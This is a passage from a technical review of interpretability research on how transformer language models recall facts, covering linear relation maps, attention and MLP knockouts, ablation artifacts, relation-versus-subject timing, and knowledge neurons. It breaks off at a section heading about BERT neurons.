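Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the linear map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. Some maps worked well on relations they were not made for, with faithfulness above 70%. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish both read a general "country of X" property. The 47 maps contain about 788 million numbers in total, but they share so much that the researchers could replace them all with a model of under a million. This model also got better results than the original method. On new subjects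 in a larger set of 79 relations, such compressed maps were right 42% of the time, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

A general "country" property is more specific than a list of related words, but it does not show how the subject and the place are connected, and neither do the bare city names in the Jack and Alice example. Linear decoding may therefore make the state appear to contain more separate facts than it does.

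Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tested what can be read from a state before any relation is named. They inserted each subject's name into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and averaged Jacobians over other subjects of the same type, such as other countries. They call the resulting readout an entity lens. It contains no information about any particular relation, and they used it at one fixed layer.

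Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the entity lens tended to rank the model's answer higher for relations where the linear maps of Hernandez and colleagues were more faithful. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. The maps' faithfulness varied from 87.5% for a country's capital to 7.5% for a person's father. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a linear map succeeds largely when the subject already evokes the answer.

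They also let the model write freely about each subject and checked whether the correct answer appeared in the text. The table gives the share of subjects for which it did, alongside the share for which the correct answer was among the lens's top five tokens.

| Attribute | Answer appears in free text | Answer in the lens's top five |
|---|---|---|
| Country of a city | 96% | 71% |
| Capital of a country | 29% | 42% |
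| Occupation of a person | 25% | 12% |
| Headquarters of a company | 23% | 2% |
| Father of a person | 11% | 1% |

The states may still hold these attributes despite the low figures. The prompt is about what a subject is known for, and few people are known for their father. The model may also never have learned some of the facts, or may represent the subject as someone else. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens produced "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. Still, the results suggest that the attributes easily read from the states are mostly the prominent ones, a much narrower set than everything the model can recall.

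Rohweder and colleagues also calculated the attributes rate for the subjects of each relation. A higher rate did not meaningfully correlate with better linear decoding in any of the seven models, and in two of them the correlation was clearly negative, at −0.40 and −0.55. The rate counts every related word, so it need not reflect how well any one relation can be decoded. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high rate as evidence that a particular fact can be decoded from the subject's vector.

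A further experiment used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and for which the model knew both. Each linear map is the sum of βWs, which depends on the subject, and a constant, b. The map for the capital relation gave the correct capital for 12 countries. It still did so for 12 when the researchers replaced its βWs with the one from the largest-city relation, but for none when they used b alone. In the reverse swap, with βWs from the capital relation in the largest-city map, the number of correct largest cities fell from 12 to 8.

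The subject's contribution can therefore support either answer, and much of the selection between them comes from the constant. But the subject's hidden state doesn't have to record which city is the capital. It could promote both cities while the constant promotes capitals in general, which is the kind of addition Chughtai and colleagues describe.

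## What happens when parts of the computation are blocked?

The model may not use the attributes found in the state at "Music". To investigate what it uses, Geva and colleagues disabled parts of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J while each model answered the roughly 1,200 CounterFact prompts it gets right. They cut attention to the final position to learn when subject and relation information arrives there. They also removed what the MLPs or the attention sublayers add at the last subject token to learn which supplies the related words.

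### Blocking attention to the final position

Attention knockout sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity, as the causal mask does. To block the subject in "Beats Music is owned by", the researchers do this in every head for attention from "by" to "Beats" and "Music". To block the relation, they do the same for attention from "by" to "is" and "owned", but "by" can still attend to itself.

Each run applies the block to a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. The researchers move the window through the model and record how the probability p of the original answer changes:

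relative change = (p with the block − p) / p

An answer that falls from 30% to 12% has lost 60% of its probability.

Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the answer's probability by up to 60% in both models. Blocking the other tokens reduced it by 35% to 45% and had its largest effect in earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to receive the relation before the subject, and Geva and colleagues found this sequence regardless of which came first in the prompt. Results were similar for windows of one to 21 layers, except that blocking the relation in a single layer of GPT-2 XL had almost no effect, probably because that model receives the relation over several layers.

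Both accounts predict the large loss from blocking the subject, but the timing is slightly more informative. Pythia 2.8B combines the tokens of an athlete's name in about two layers, so if the final position used only the subject's identity, that information could move there early. A late transfer fits enrichment better because the attributes take many layers to build up. But this is weak evidence, since the identity could also stay at the subject position until the upper MLPs use it.

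Part of the 60% loss comes from blocking attention to the first token of the prompt, which usually does considerable damage in GPT-style models whatever that token is. In the running example, the first token is "Beats", which is part of the subject. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest loss from blocking the subject shrank to 40%. In GPT-J, the loss from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 fell from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained, in the same order. The 40% figure may be too low because leaving the first position open can leave part of the subject's name readable, or all of it if the name is a single token.

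### Which of these results hold in other models?

The late transfer from the subject appears in many other models. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on CounterFact, using 672 prompts for its main comparison. In GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, blocking the subject did the most damage in the later middle layers. The same was true in Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using standard attention.

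The relation-first, subject-second order is less general. Mamba depends on the relation tokens mainly in its later layers. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested three multilingual models and found that non-subject tokens mattered in all layers. Their influence in XGLM was greatest in the early layers but lasted to the end, while in EuroLLM and mT5 it peaked once early and again late. Fierro and colleagues conclude that this kind of blocking alone cannot establish which path the relation takes.

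The size of the loss also depends on how the model reaches its answer. Saynova and colleagues ran the same test in GPT-2 XL on their separate sets of prompts. Blocking the subject caused a loss of about 80% for facts that the model had probably memorized, 40% for guesses, and 7% for ordinary text with no fact to complete. There was almost no loss for answers about invented subjects, which the model must have reached through shortcuts. Blocking early information from the other tokens caused a 50% loss for guesses and a smaller loss for memorized facts. They suggest that the original results average over recall and guesswork. If so, the transfer from the subject is more important to real recall than the 60% figure implies, and the early transfer from the relation is less important.

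Strong transfer of information from the subject to the final position doesn't guarantee a correct answer. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much attention from the final position to the subject contributes in Llama 3 8B, without blocking anything. The contribution was large in the middle layers both for correct answers and for wrong answers that drew on associations with the subject. It was consistently smaller for wrong answers that had little to do with the subject.

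### Removing what the sublayers add to the subject

In the second design, sublayer knockout, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs to zero, but only at the last subject token, "Music". This deletes ten m(l) terms from the formula for the hidden state at that token and leaves the attention terms in place. They then deleted ten attention terms instead and left the MLP terms in place. In both cases, the later layers at "Music" still ran on the resulting state.

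The attributes rate is the share of related words among the subject's top 50 tokens. In GPT-2 XL, it is normally close to 50% at layer 40. Removing early MLPs reduced the rate at that layer by about 88% on average, which would leave roughly 6%. Removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar contrast.

This is the main causal evidence that early MLPs carry out enrichment. It shows that the related words in the projection depend on those MLPs. But the experiment did not measure whether the model still answered "Apple", so it doesn't show whether losing those words affects the answer.

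A damaged state could also produce a low rate. A random draw from the vocabulary would score around 2%, since about 1,150 of 50,000 tokens count as related, and the average of a name's starting vectors scores 4%. A rate near 6% would be expected if the knockout had removed the attributes and kept the subject's identity, but also if it had left a state that later layers could not process. Ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL and more than a third of GPT-J. A useful control would check whether a probe can still identify the subject after the knockout.

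This experiment also doesn't distinguish between the strong forms of the two accounts. That would require zeroing the MLPs at the final position, but this experiment knocked out the MLPs at the subject. Those could be essential under either account, if only because they help the model identify the subject from the tokens of its name.

### Giving later attention an early version of the subject

Another experiment by Geva and colleagues links the subject's processing more closely to the answer. They saved the subject's states from an early point in GPT-2 XL, either the starting vectors or the output of layer 1, 5, 10 or 20. They then gave these to the attention sublayers in later layers in place of the current states. For example, a head in layer 30 might read the state of "Music" from layer 5.

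An extraction occurred when the output of an attention sublayer at the final position, projected onto the vocabulary, ranked the model's eventual answer first. In the intact model, this happened in at least one layer for 68% of prompts. Replacing the subject's states with states from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same at the other positions had a weaker effect, which suggests that the relation words need less processing before attention can use them.

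This result is harder to explain if the subject state only needs to identify the subject, because a few layers should be enough for that. It supports the claim that attention relies on something the model adds to the subject state over many layers. However, heads in layer 30 were trained to read states from layer 29, and an early state may contain the same information in a format they cannot use.

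The results for the non-subject tokens show that format can matter a great deal. The extraction rate was 5% with these tokens' starting vectors and 59% with their states after a single layer. That layer is unlikely to have retrieved many facts about words such as "is" and "owned", and may only have put their vectors in a format that later attention can read. A format mismatch could also account for some of the loss at the subject, although it is a less natural explanation for differences between later layers, such as 5 and 20.

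### Do other model families depend on the same sublayers?

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* extended these tests to 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families, including LLaMA and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further. For each model, it used 100 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly. Two of its tests, severing and knockout, rank attention and MLPs differently.

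Severing builds on causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores a clean hidden state. Here, restoring the state at the last subject token recovers some of the answer's probability. The researchers repeat the restoration while holding either an attention output or an MLP output at its noisy value. If the recovery shrinks, it depended on that sublayer. The table shows how much the recovery shrank when they severed each type of sublayer at the layer where its effects were most concentrated.

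| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 84% |

By this measure, MLPs matter far more in every model, and attention matters least in the two Qwen-based ones.

The knockout test follows Geva and colleagues' sublayer design, but with windows of five layers instead of ten. Its score is also more lenient than the attributes rate. A token counts if a separate language model gives it a similarity of at least 0.7 to any word in the subject's Wikipedia text. For example, "combat" and "fight" match at 0.71, but "movie" and "cinema" fail at 0.68. Blocking early MLPs substantially lowered the score in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, while blocking early attention did so in the two Qwen-based models. The study concludes that attention contributes more than MLPs to recall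 in the Qwen-based models.

The study gives more weight to the knockout on the grounds that information can bypass a single severed attention layer, which could explain why severing attention had so little effect. But the two tests also measure different outcomes, the probability of the correct answer for severing and the number of related words the model produces for the knockout. Early attention could therefore be important for the related words and much less important for the particular fact in the prompt.

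Blocking early attention also prevents "Music" from receiving information about "Beats", so the related words would change even if attention stored no facts and only assembled the name. To check this, the researchers repeated the restoration test, without the severing step, on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Early attention in the Qwen-based models still had a strong effect, so assembling names cannot be the whole explanation. When a prompt opens with a single-token subject, attention at that token can draw only on the token itself, but it still applies its own weight matrices, which could add associations much as an MLP does.

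Models from the same family sometimes gave different results in the knockout test. LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention, but the larger LLaMA-3.1-8B depended on early MLPs. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen depended on both, and the 7-billion-parameter one gave inconsistent results. The researchers compared the models' MLP sizes, number and type of attention heads, and vocabularies, but no single feature explained the pattern.

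If early attention supplies associations in Qwen models, the claim that early MLPs perform enrichment is too general. The broader claim that models load facts onto the subject could still be true, because this attention acts at the last subject token. The knockout was not applied at the final position, so it provides no evidence that Qwen looks facts up there.

### Why is zero a problematic replacement?

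Later layers never learned to treat zero as "no information", so setting a sublayer's output to zero is not equivalent to switching it off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason. The alternatives it lists include mean ablation, which inserts a component's average output, and resample ablation, which inserts its output from a different prompt.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion removes what the output conveyed about the prompt. Spoofing occurs when the replacement misleads later layers, either by resembling the output for some other prompt or by producing a combination that never arose in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that harms the model least. This constant and zero are both the same for every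 prompt, so they delete the same amount of information, and any additional damage from zeroing must come from spoofing.

For the median component in GPT-2 small, replacing the output with the best constant caused only 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero. The test covered single components on a task about names in a sentence, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to zeroing ten layers during factual recall. But it shows that most of the damage from zeroing can be unrelated to lost information.

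GPT-2 may be an especially poor model for zero ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation on grammar tests. In Llama, Mistral and several other models, the two methods gave almost identical patterns of damage, with correlations of 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where average activity is often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Zeroing may therefore disrupt GPT-2 more than newer models, which also complicates comparisons between model families.

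The gap between MLPs and attention may also be partly general rather than specific to recalling facts. According to *GatePrune* (2025), earlier work found attention sublayers far more redundant than MLPs in many middle and late layers. *ElastiFormer* (2024) removed randomly chosen parts of Gemma 2 2B, and the model's performance fell faster when MLP layers were skipped than when attention heads were removed. Neither result concerns early layers at a subject token, and a head is a smaller unit than an MLP. Still, the contrast between 88% and 30% would be more convincing if the same knockouts were also run on a task that requires no facts.

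### Leaks and side effects of blocked attention

Attention knockout avoids inserting zeros into the hidden state, but it increases the attention on the positions that aren't blocked, because the weights in each head must still add up to 1. Suppose a head at "by" puts a combined 80% of its weight on "Beats" and "Music". If those two are blocked, "is", "owned" and "by" share 100% of the weight instead of 20%, so the head passes on five times as much of their contents. This increase may cause some of the fall in probability.

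Information can also get around the block. If "owned" has already taken in information from "Music" in layer 10, "by" can pick up some of it from "owned" in layer 25, even though its own connection to "Music" is blocked. This makes the blocked connection look less important than it is, so a large loss in probability is still evidence that the connection matters. But we can't use the probability left after a block to measure how much of the answer came from elsewhere.

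Wider windows reduce leakage but disrupt more of the model. Endy and colleagues point out that nine layers make up 37.5% of their smallest models, where blocking did much more damage. They also found that in the first version of Mamba, preventing the final token from drawing on itself in the last nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 100%, however low it had been before. Lost information can hardly explain this increase, and they leave it unexplained.

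### Can other components hide a loss?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They replaced one attention layer's output at the final position with its output from other CounterFact prompts. In the examples they describe, attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer than in the intact model, and some late MLPs that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. Both changes made up for part of the loss, so the fall in the answer's score understated the replaced layer's original contribution.

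This looks like a backup system that switches on after damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a simpler explanation. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each one, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed the activity of these core neurons in steps and measured how much other units contributed:

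E(λ) = own + γλ

λ is the strength of the core signal. It is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part of a unit's contribution that does not depend on the core signal, and γ measures how strongly the unit responds to it. Of 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. A unit with a negative γ already works against the core neurons in the normal model, so weakening them also weakens the opposition. The apparent repair needs no special mechanism.

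Both studies measured effects on the final output, and neither tested early layers at the subject. If similar compensation occurs there, the 88% fall from removing early MLPs would understate their role. Attention could also play a substantial role in that case, despite small figures such as the fall of less than 30% in GPT-2 XL or the 8% for severing attention in Qwen.

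## How does the relation select one attribute?

Blocking attention showed that the final position depends on the subject, but not what information attention moves there. Attention could move "Apple" itself, or only the identity of Beats Music, which later MLPs would then turn into "Apple". In either case, the causal mask means that "owned by" can only take effect when attention reads from the subject, or later.

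### Does attention deliver the answer?

Geva and colleagues also counted extractions by MLPs, where an MLP's output at the final position ranks the eventual answer first. This happened for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 68.2% for attention. In GPT-J, the figures were 41% and 76.7%. In some prompts, an MLP ranked the answer first after attention had already done so, and in others attention never did.

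Extraction depends on both the subject and the rest of the prompt. When the researchers stopped the final position from attending to the subject, attention's extraction rate in GPT-2 XL fell to 30.2%. Blocking attention to the other tokens instead lowered it to 31.5%. When the final position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the rate was 44.4%, so these two positions hold much of the information used for extraction. Some extraction may still occur without attention to the subject because other tokens have already picked up information about it, or because the relation alone makes certain answers likely.

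Attention does more than copy the most prominent word from the subject's state, since the answers it extracted ranked only about 1,000th there on average. Part of the explanation lies in the weights of the attention heads. Each head multiplies the state it reads by a fixed matrix W. Geva and colleagues calculated what W would do to the starting vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary, which form the columns of a matrix E:

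G = Eᵀ W E

For every pair of tokens, G has an entry that measures how strongly reading one promotes the other. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among a head's ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL links "iPod" to "Apple". In that model, 150 heads had such links, and seven each extracted the answer for at least 10% of prompts.

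As with the linear maps, the fact may then be in the weights and not in the subject's state, so extraction by attention is weak evidence that the state already held the attribute. Many of the links also aren't facts about particular subjects. One frequently used head links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese", the kind of guesses from names that Saynova and colleagues separated from real recall.

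### Splitting a head's output by its source

Chughtai and colleagues examined individual heads in Pythia 2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts that covered ten relations. They relied on direct logit attribution, a method that breaks a word's logit, its score before the model calculates probabilities, into contributions from individual components. This is possible because each component adds its output to the hidden state. A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it reads, so the researchers could split its contribution further:

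contribution to word o = Σₖ αₖ (xₖW) · u(o)

Here αₖ is the head's attention weight on position k, xₖ is the hidden state there, and u(o) is the vector the model uses to score the word o. Some terms come from the subject's tokens and others from the relation's tokens.

Chughtai and colleagues call a head a subject head if more than ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer comes from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. A relation head has the reverse ratio, and all other heads are mixed. They acknowledge that the cutoff of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Among the ten heads that contributed most to each answer, 37% were subject heads, 33% were relation heads and 30% were mixed.

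Subject heads supply facts about the subject even when the question is about something else. A head in layer 22 promotes "basketball" and "NBA" when it attends to "Michael Jordan". When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still extracts "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. So an attribute can reach the final position without the question selecting it.

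Relation heads promote many possible answers to the question, whatever the subject. When the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, one of these heads promotes "England", "Netherlands", "France" and "Germany". To test whether such heads depend on the subject, the researchers took the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete and inserted them into a prompt about another. On average, the model did no worse on the sports question.

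Mixed heads do both jobs. In one mixed head, the tokens of "plays the sport of" raised the score of "games" by 1.08 and that of "basketball" by 1.03. The tokens of "Michael Jordan" added 0.40 to "basketball" and less to "games", which put "basketball" ahead. In this analysis, MLPs at the final position behaved much like relation heads, raising many answers of the right type without favoring the correct one.

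### How can addition pick out Italy?

Some invented scores show how contributions that ignore each other can still produce the right answer. Suppose that, for "The Colosseum is in the country of", one group of components responds only to the subject and another only to the relation:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Colosseum | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| is in the country of | 2.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
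| Total | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

The subject's contribution favors Rome and the relation's favors Spain, but the total favors Italy. If these were the only three candidates, Italy would get a probability of 72%, Rome 16% and Spain 12%. If the prompt asked for the city instead, the relation might add 2 to Rome and nothing to the others. Rome would then lead Italy by 4.5 to 2, even though the subject's contribution would be the same. The relation can therefore determine the answer without affecting what the heads take from the subject.

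Pythia 2.8B's actual ranking for this prompt looks similar. "Italy" comes first, followed by "Albania", a country with no connection to the Colosseum, and then "Rome", which is connected with the Colosseum but is not a country.

Chughtai and colleagues estimated how much each type of component contributed to the right answer's score across their dataset, leaving out several components that lowered it. Subject heads contributed 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution in turn, without letting later components react, so that the compensation seen in earlier ablation studies could not hide the damage. The model's error rose for all eight relations they report. For sports, removing subject heads raised it by 17%, while removing relation heads raised it by 254%. For the name of an athlete's league, removing subject heads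 raised it by 170% and removing relation heads by 97%.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a theoretical model, with a single attention layer and no MLP, that also splits recall of the attribute between a relation head and a subject head. The subject head filters out attributes that do not belong to the subject.

Direct logit attribution credits a component only for what its output contributes directly to the final scores. Suppose a head brings the identity of the Colosseum to the final position and a later MLP converts that identity into "Italy". The MLP would get credit for "Italy", but the head might get almost none. The method can therefore show that some heads deliver attributes, but not that they deliver nothing else.

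### Why can't addition be the whole story?

Addition fails when two relations can have the same answers and the facts about different subjects conflict. The Jack and Alice example showed this for a linear MLP, and the same problem arises for any number of attention heads and MLPs if each one responds only to the subject s or only to the relation r. The score of a candidate answer o then always has this form:

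score(o) = a(s, o) + b(r, o)

Suppose that Nina was born in France and has Italian citizenship, while Paul was born in Italy and has French citizenship. For "born in" and "citizen of" to get the right answers for both people, four inequalities must hold:

1. Nina, born in: a(Nina, France) + b(born, France) > a(Nina, Italy) + b(born, Italy)
2. Nina, citizen of: a(Nina, Italy) + b(citizen, Italy) > a(Nina, France) + b(citizen, France)
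3. Paul, born in: a(Paul, Italy) + b(born, Italy) > a(Paul, France) + b(born, France)
4. Paul, citizen of: a(Paul, France) + b(citizen, France) > a(Paul, Italy) + b(citizen, Italy)

If all four hold, the sum of the left-hand sides must be greater than the sum of the right-hand sides. But both sums contain the same eight terms, so they are equal, and at least one of the four answers must be wrong or tied.

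Adding just the two inequalities for Nina shows where the conflict comes from. Everything specific to Nina cancels, which leaves a condition on the relations:

d(France) > d(Italy), where d(o) = b(born, o) − b(citizen, o)

The "born in" prompt must favor France over Italy more than the "citizen of" prompt does, but the facts about Paul require the opposite. The same conflict arises with three people if one was born in France and is Italian, another was born in Italy and is Spanish, and the third was born in Spain and is French.

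Capitals and largest cities create no such loop. To get both answers right for Turkey, the capital relation must favor Ankara over Istanbul more than the largest-city relation does, but no other country has Istanbul as its capital and Ankara as its largest city. Addition can therefore answer both questions, which helps explain why Rohweder and colleagues could often swap the subject's contributions between these two relations and still get the right city.

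*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* studies a case where addition must fail. In its artificial dataset, every relation uses the same set of answers but pairs them with subjects at random, one answer per subject, so any two relations that differ contain at least one loop. Small transformers still learned this task, so training can produce a readout that depends jointly on subject and relation when the facts require one.

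### Where could subject and relation interact?

One possibility is that the relation controls how strongly different heads read the subject. Suppose one head reads a person's country of birth and another reads their citizenship:

score(o) = α(r) · birth(s, o) + β(r) · citizenship(s, o)

Let birth(s, o) be 1 if person s was born in country o and 0 otherwise, and define citizenship(s, o) in the same way. If "born in" sets the attention weights to α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, France scores 0.8 for Nina and 0.2 for Paul, while Italy scores 0.2 for Nina and 0.8 for Paul. If "citizen of" reverses the weights, all four answers are correct. This works because multiplying by the weights now makes the subject's effect depend on the relation.

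Chughtai and colleagues looked for this kind of steering in Pythia 2.8B and found only a handful of cases, all involving countries. One head attended more to the subject when the prompt asked for a country or city. However, their dataset rarely required steering. The questions cover an athlete's sport, league and country, or a landmark's country, continent and city. Each question about a given subject has a different type of answer, so addition can usually distinguish them. The rarity of steering in this dataset does not imply that it would be rare for birthplaces and citizenships. Steering does occur in prompts that open with a year. Niwa and colleagues found that disabling the heads most sensitive to the relation changes some answers to these prompts.

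Information about the subject and the relation can also combine before the final position. In Pythia 6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a head in layer 26 that attended only to the relation's tokens but promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When they stopped the relation's tokens from attending to the subject, the head promoted much the same sports for every athlete. Information about the athlete must therefore have reached words such as "sport" before the head read them. A head that seems to respond only to the relation may thus also be using information about the subject.

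The third possibility is that an MLP at the final position combines the subject and relation information, as query-dependent retrieval proposes. The inequalities show that at least one component uses both, but they do not show at which of these places this happens.

### Does the relation take control first?

If the relation steers attention to the subject, it must reach the final position before attention finishes reading the subject. The earlier blocking experiments suggested this order in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested this order with activation patching in four newer models.

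The prompt "The capital of France is" normally produces "Paris". Agarwal replaced the hidden state at its final position with the one from "The official language of France is". If the model then answered "French", the inserted state had transferred the relation. To test whether the subject transferred, Agarwal inserted the state from "The capital of Japan is" and checked whether the answer became "Tokyo". Agarwal tested every second layer and counted control as starting at the first tested layer where more than 40% of transfers succeeded, provided the next tested layer also exceeded 40%. The last column uses a threshold of 50%.

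| Model | Layers in model | Relation takes control | Subject takes control | Gap | Gap at 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 10 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 6 |

The relation came first in every model at all four thresholds Agarwal tried, from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold. In Llama-3.2-3B, it shrank from 12 layers to 4 when the threshold rose from 40% to 50%.

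In the first test, the model might simply have copied "French", the correct answer to the prompt that supplied the inserted state. Agarwal therefore also used states from prompts about a different country. When the state from "The official language of Japan is" goes into "The capital of France is", copying would produce "Japanese", while transferring only the relation would produce "French". At the best layer for each model, 79% to 86% of these transfers produced the answer expected from transferring only the relation, and at most 11% produced a copy. "French" is not the right answer to either original prompt, so the model must have combined the inserted relation with the subject still in the prompt.

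Agarwal also used pairs that differed in both relation and subject to test which determined the answer at each layer. In the middle layers, the relation did, giving answers like "French". In later layers, the model gave the inserted state's complete answer, such as "Japanese". The switch happened at layer 18 in both Llama models, 24 in Phi-2 and 32 in Qwen2.5-3B, within one tested layer of where the subject began to determine the answer in the first experiment. Random vectors almost never produced either kind of answer.

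These results are consistent with the final position first representing a question, such as "which language?", and later receiving information about the subject. All of Agarwal's templates put the relation first, so "capital" came before "France" in the prompt. The results also show that the state at "France" was still useful for a language question. The experiment does not distinguish whether that state contains "French" as an attribute or only identifies France for a later MLP.

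The subject may also reach the final position earlier than the table suggests, because the table shows when an inserted subject takes control, not when the subject arrives. If the model keeps reading the subject until the later layers, an inserted state about Japan can fail because later attention reads "France" again and overwrites it. The original relation's tokens also remain readable, but the inserted relation is usually not overwritten, so the model apparently does not rely on rereading them.

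Agarwal also replaced the state at the subject's token. In early and middle layers, this changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time, compared with about 2% for replacing the state at the final position. In late layers, the pattern reversed. Agarwal concludes that the subject information exists early and that the delay comes from moving it. However, at the first layers the state contains little more than the word "Japan", and replacing "France" with "Japan" should change the answer whether or not the state already contains "Tokyo". The early result therefore shows that the subject's identity is available but doesn't establish that its attributes are.

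### Can a relation be moved on its own?

Earlier experiments support the idea that the final position holds a question without a subject. Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, moved relations between prompts in Mistral 7B. They used the template "Given France, the capital of this one is", which puts the subject first, so the state at "France" cannot depend on the question. They copied the final position's states from one prompt to another, starting at the first layer and stopping at different points.

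When the copying stopped at a layer between 9 and 17, the model applied the copied relation to the new subject in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the relation. When the copying continued to a layer between 18 and 32, the model usually gave the answer to the original prompt instead. The copied states therefore represented the relation in the earlier layers and came to include the subject in the later ones.

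Wang and colleagues also inserted relation states into prompts that contained no question, such as "Given France,". For most relations, the model was then about as accurate as it was with a full question. Company CEOs were among the exceptions. The inserted state can evidently replace the words of the question, though the rest of the model must still find the answer.

The order is less clear for other prompts. When Wang and colleagues put the relation before the subject, the relation's effects at the final position still appeared first, but by a smaller margin. In language tasks such as forming the past tense, the subject's effects appeared first. This conflicts with the general pattern that Agarwal reports, since five of Agarwal's eight prompt types concern word forms or opposites. The difference may come from the methods, though neither study tested this explanation. For these timing results,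 Wang and colleagues corrupted the subject or relation with noise and measured whether restoring one state helped, whereas Agarwal tested whether a state could override another prompt's answer. A state might contain enough information about a verb to help restore the right answer long before it could override the answer to a prompt about a different verb.

### Which heads carry the relation?

Popovič and Färber trained probes to identify the relation, and these worked best when given each attention head's contribution separately. In Qwen3-4B, a probe that used the combined state after attention picked the correct relation out of five 75% of the time, compared with 90% for a probe that used the separate contributions. In three Llama models, accuracy rose less, from 84–87% to 90–91%.

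Some relations were much easier to identify than others. In a harder test with 16 relations, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B scored 99% for the constellation a star belongs to but only 40% for "part of", on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The probe was generally more precise for relations whose signal was concentrated in fewer heads. A specific relation may therefore produce a distinctive signal in a few heads, while a broad one such as "part of" may depend on weaker signals across many. Popovič and Färber did not disable these heads, so their results show where the relation can be read but not which heads the model needs to select the answer.

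## Do knowledge neurons belong to facts or to queries?

If a few MLP neurons store the fact that Apple owns Beats Music, they should contribute to the answer however someone phrases the question. If retrieval instead depends on the query, "Beats Music is owned by" and "Beats Music belongs to" might use different neurons. Researchers have tested this by scoring each neuron's contribution to an answer, comparing the top neurons across paraphrases, and switching those neurons off.

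### How to score a neuron

Dai and colleagues, who introduced knowledge neurons, worked with a version of BERT that has 12 layers and 36,864 MLP neurons. Take the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___" and a single neuron. Let w̄ be the neuron's normal activity, and let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers set that activity to w. The neuron's score is

score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

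P′ is the slope, or how fast the probability changes with the neuron's activity. As α runs from 0 to 1, the neuron's activity goes from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the changes in probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. This method, called integrated gradients, is safer than taking the slope at one point, because that slope can be close to zero when the model gives the answer a probability near 1.

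Because the formula varies only one neuron, the integral has a simple value:

score = P(w̄) − P(0)

If "Dublin" has a probability of 30% normally and 24% when the neuron is silenced, the score is 0.06. The score therefore measures the neuron's influence on the answer, which could be high because the neuron promotes "Dublin" itself or because it suppresses words that are not place names.

### Filtering across paraphrases

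Many high-scoring neurons may respond to grammar or to a particular word in the prompt. To remove them, Dai and colleagues compared several phrasings of each fact, using prompts from ParaRel, which supplied an average of 8.63 templates for each of 34 relations. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons selected for more than about 70% of the fact's phrasings, adjusting this cutoff for each relation until its facts averaged two to five neurons each.

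This left 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's top layers. The number is small partly because the procedure moves the cutoff until few neurons remain. The low overlap between the neurons of different facts is more informative. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 0.09 neurons, and two with the same relation shared 1.23. When the researchers ranked neurons by activity alone, those averages rose to 1.92 and 2.85.

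### What the neurons do in BERT

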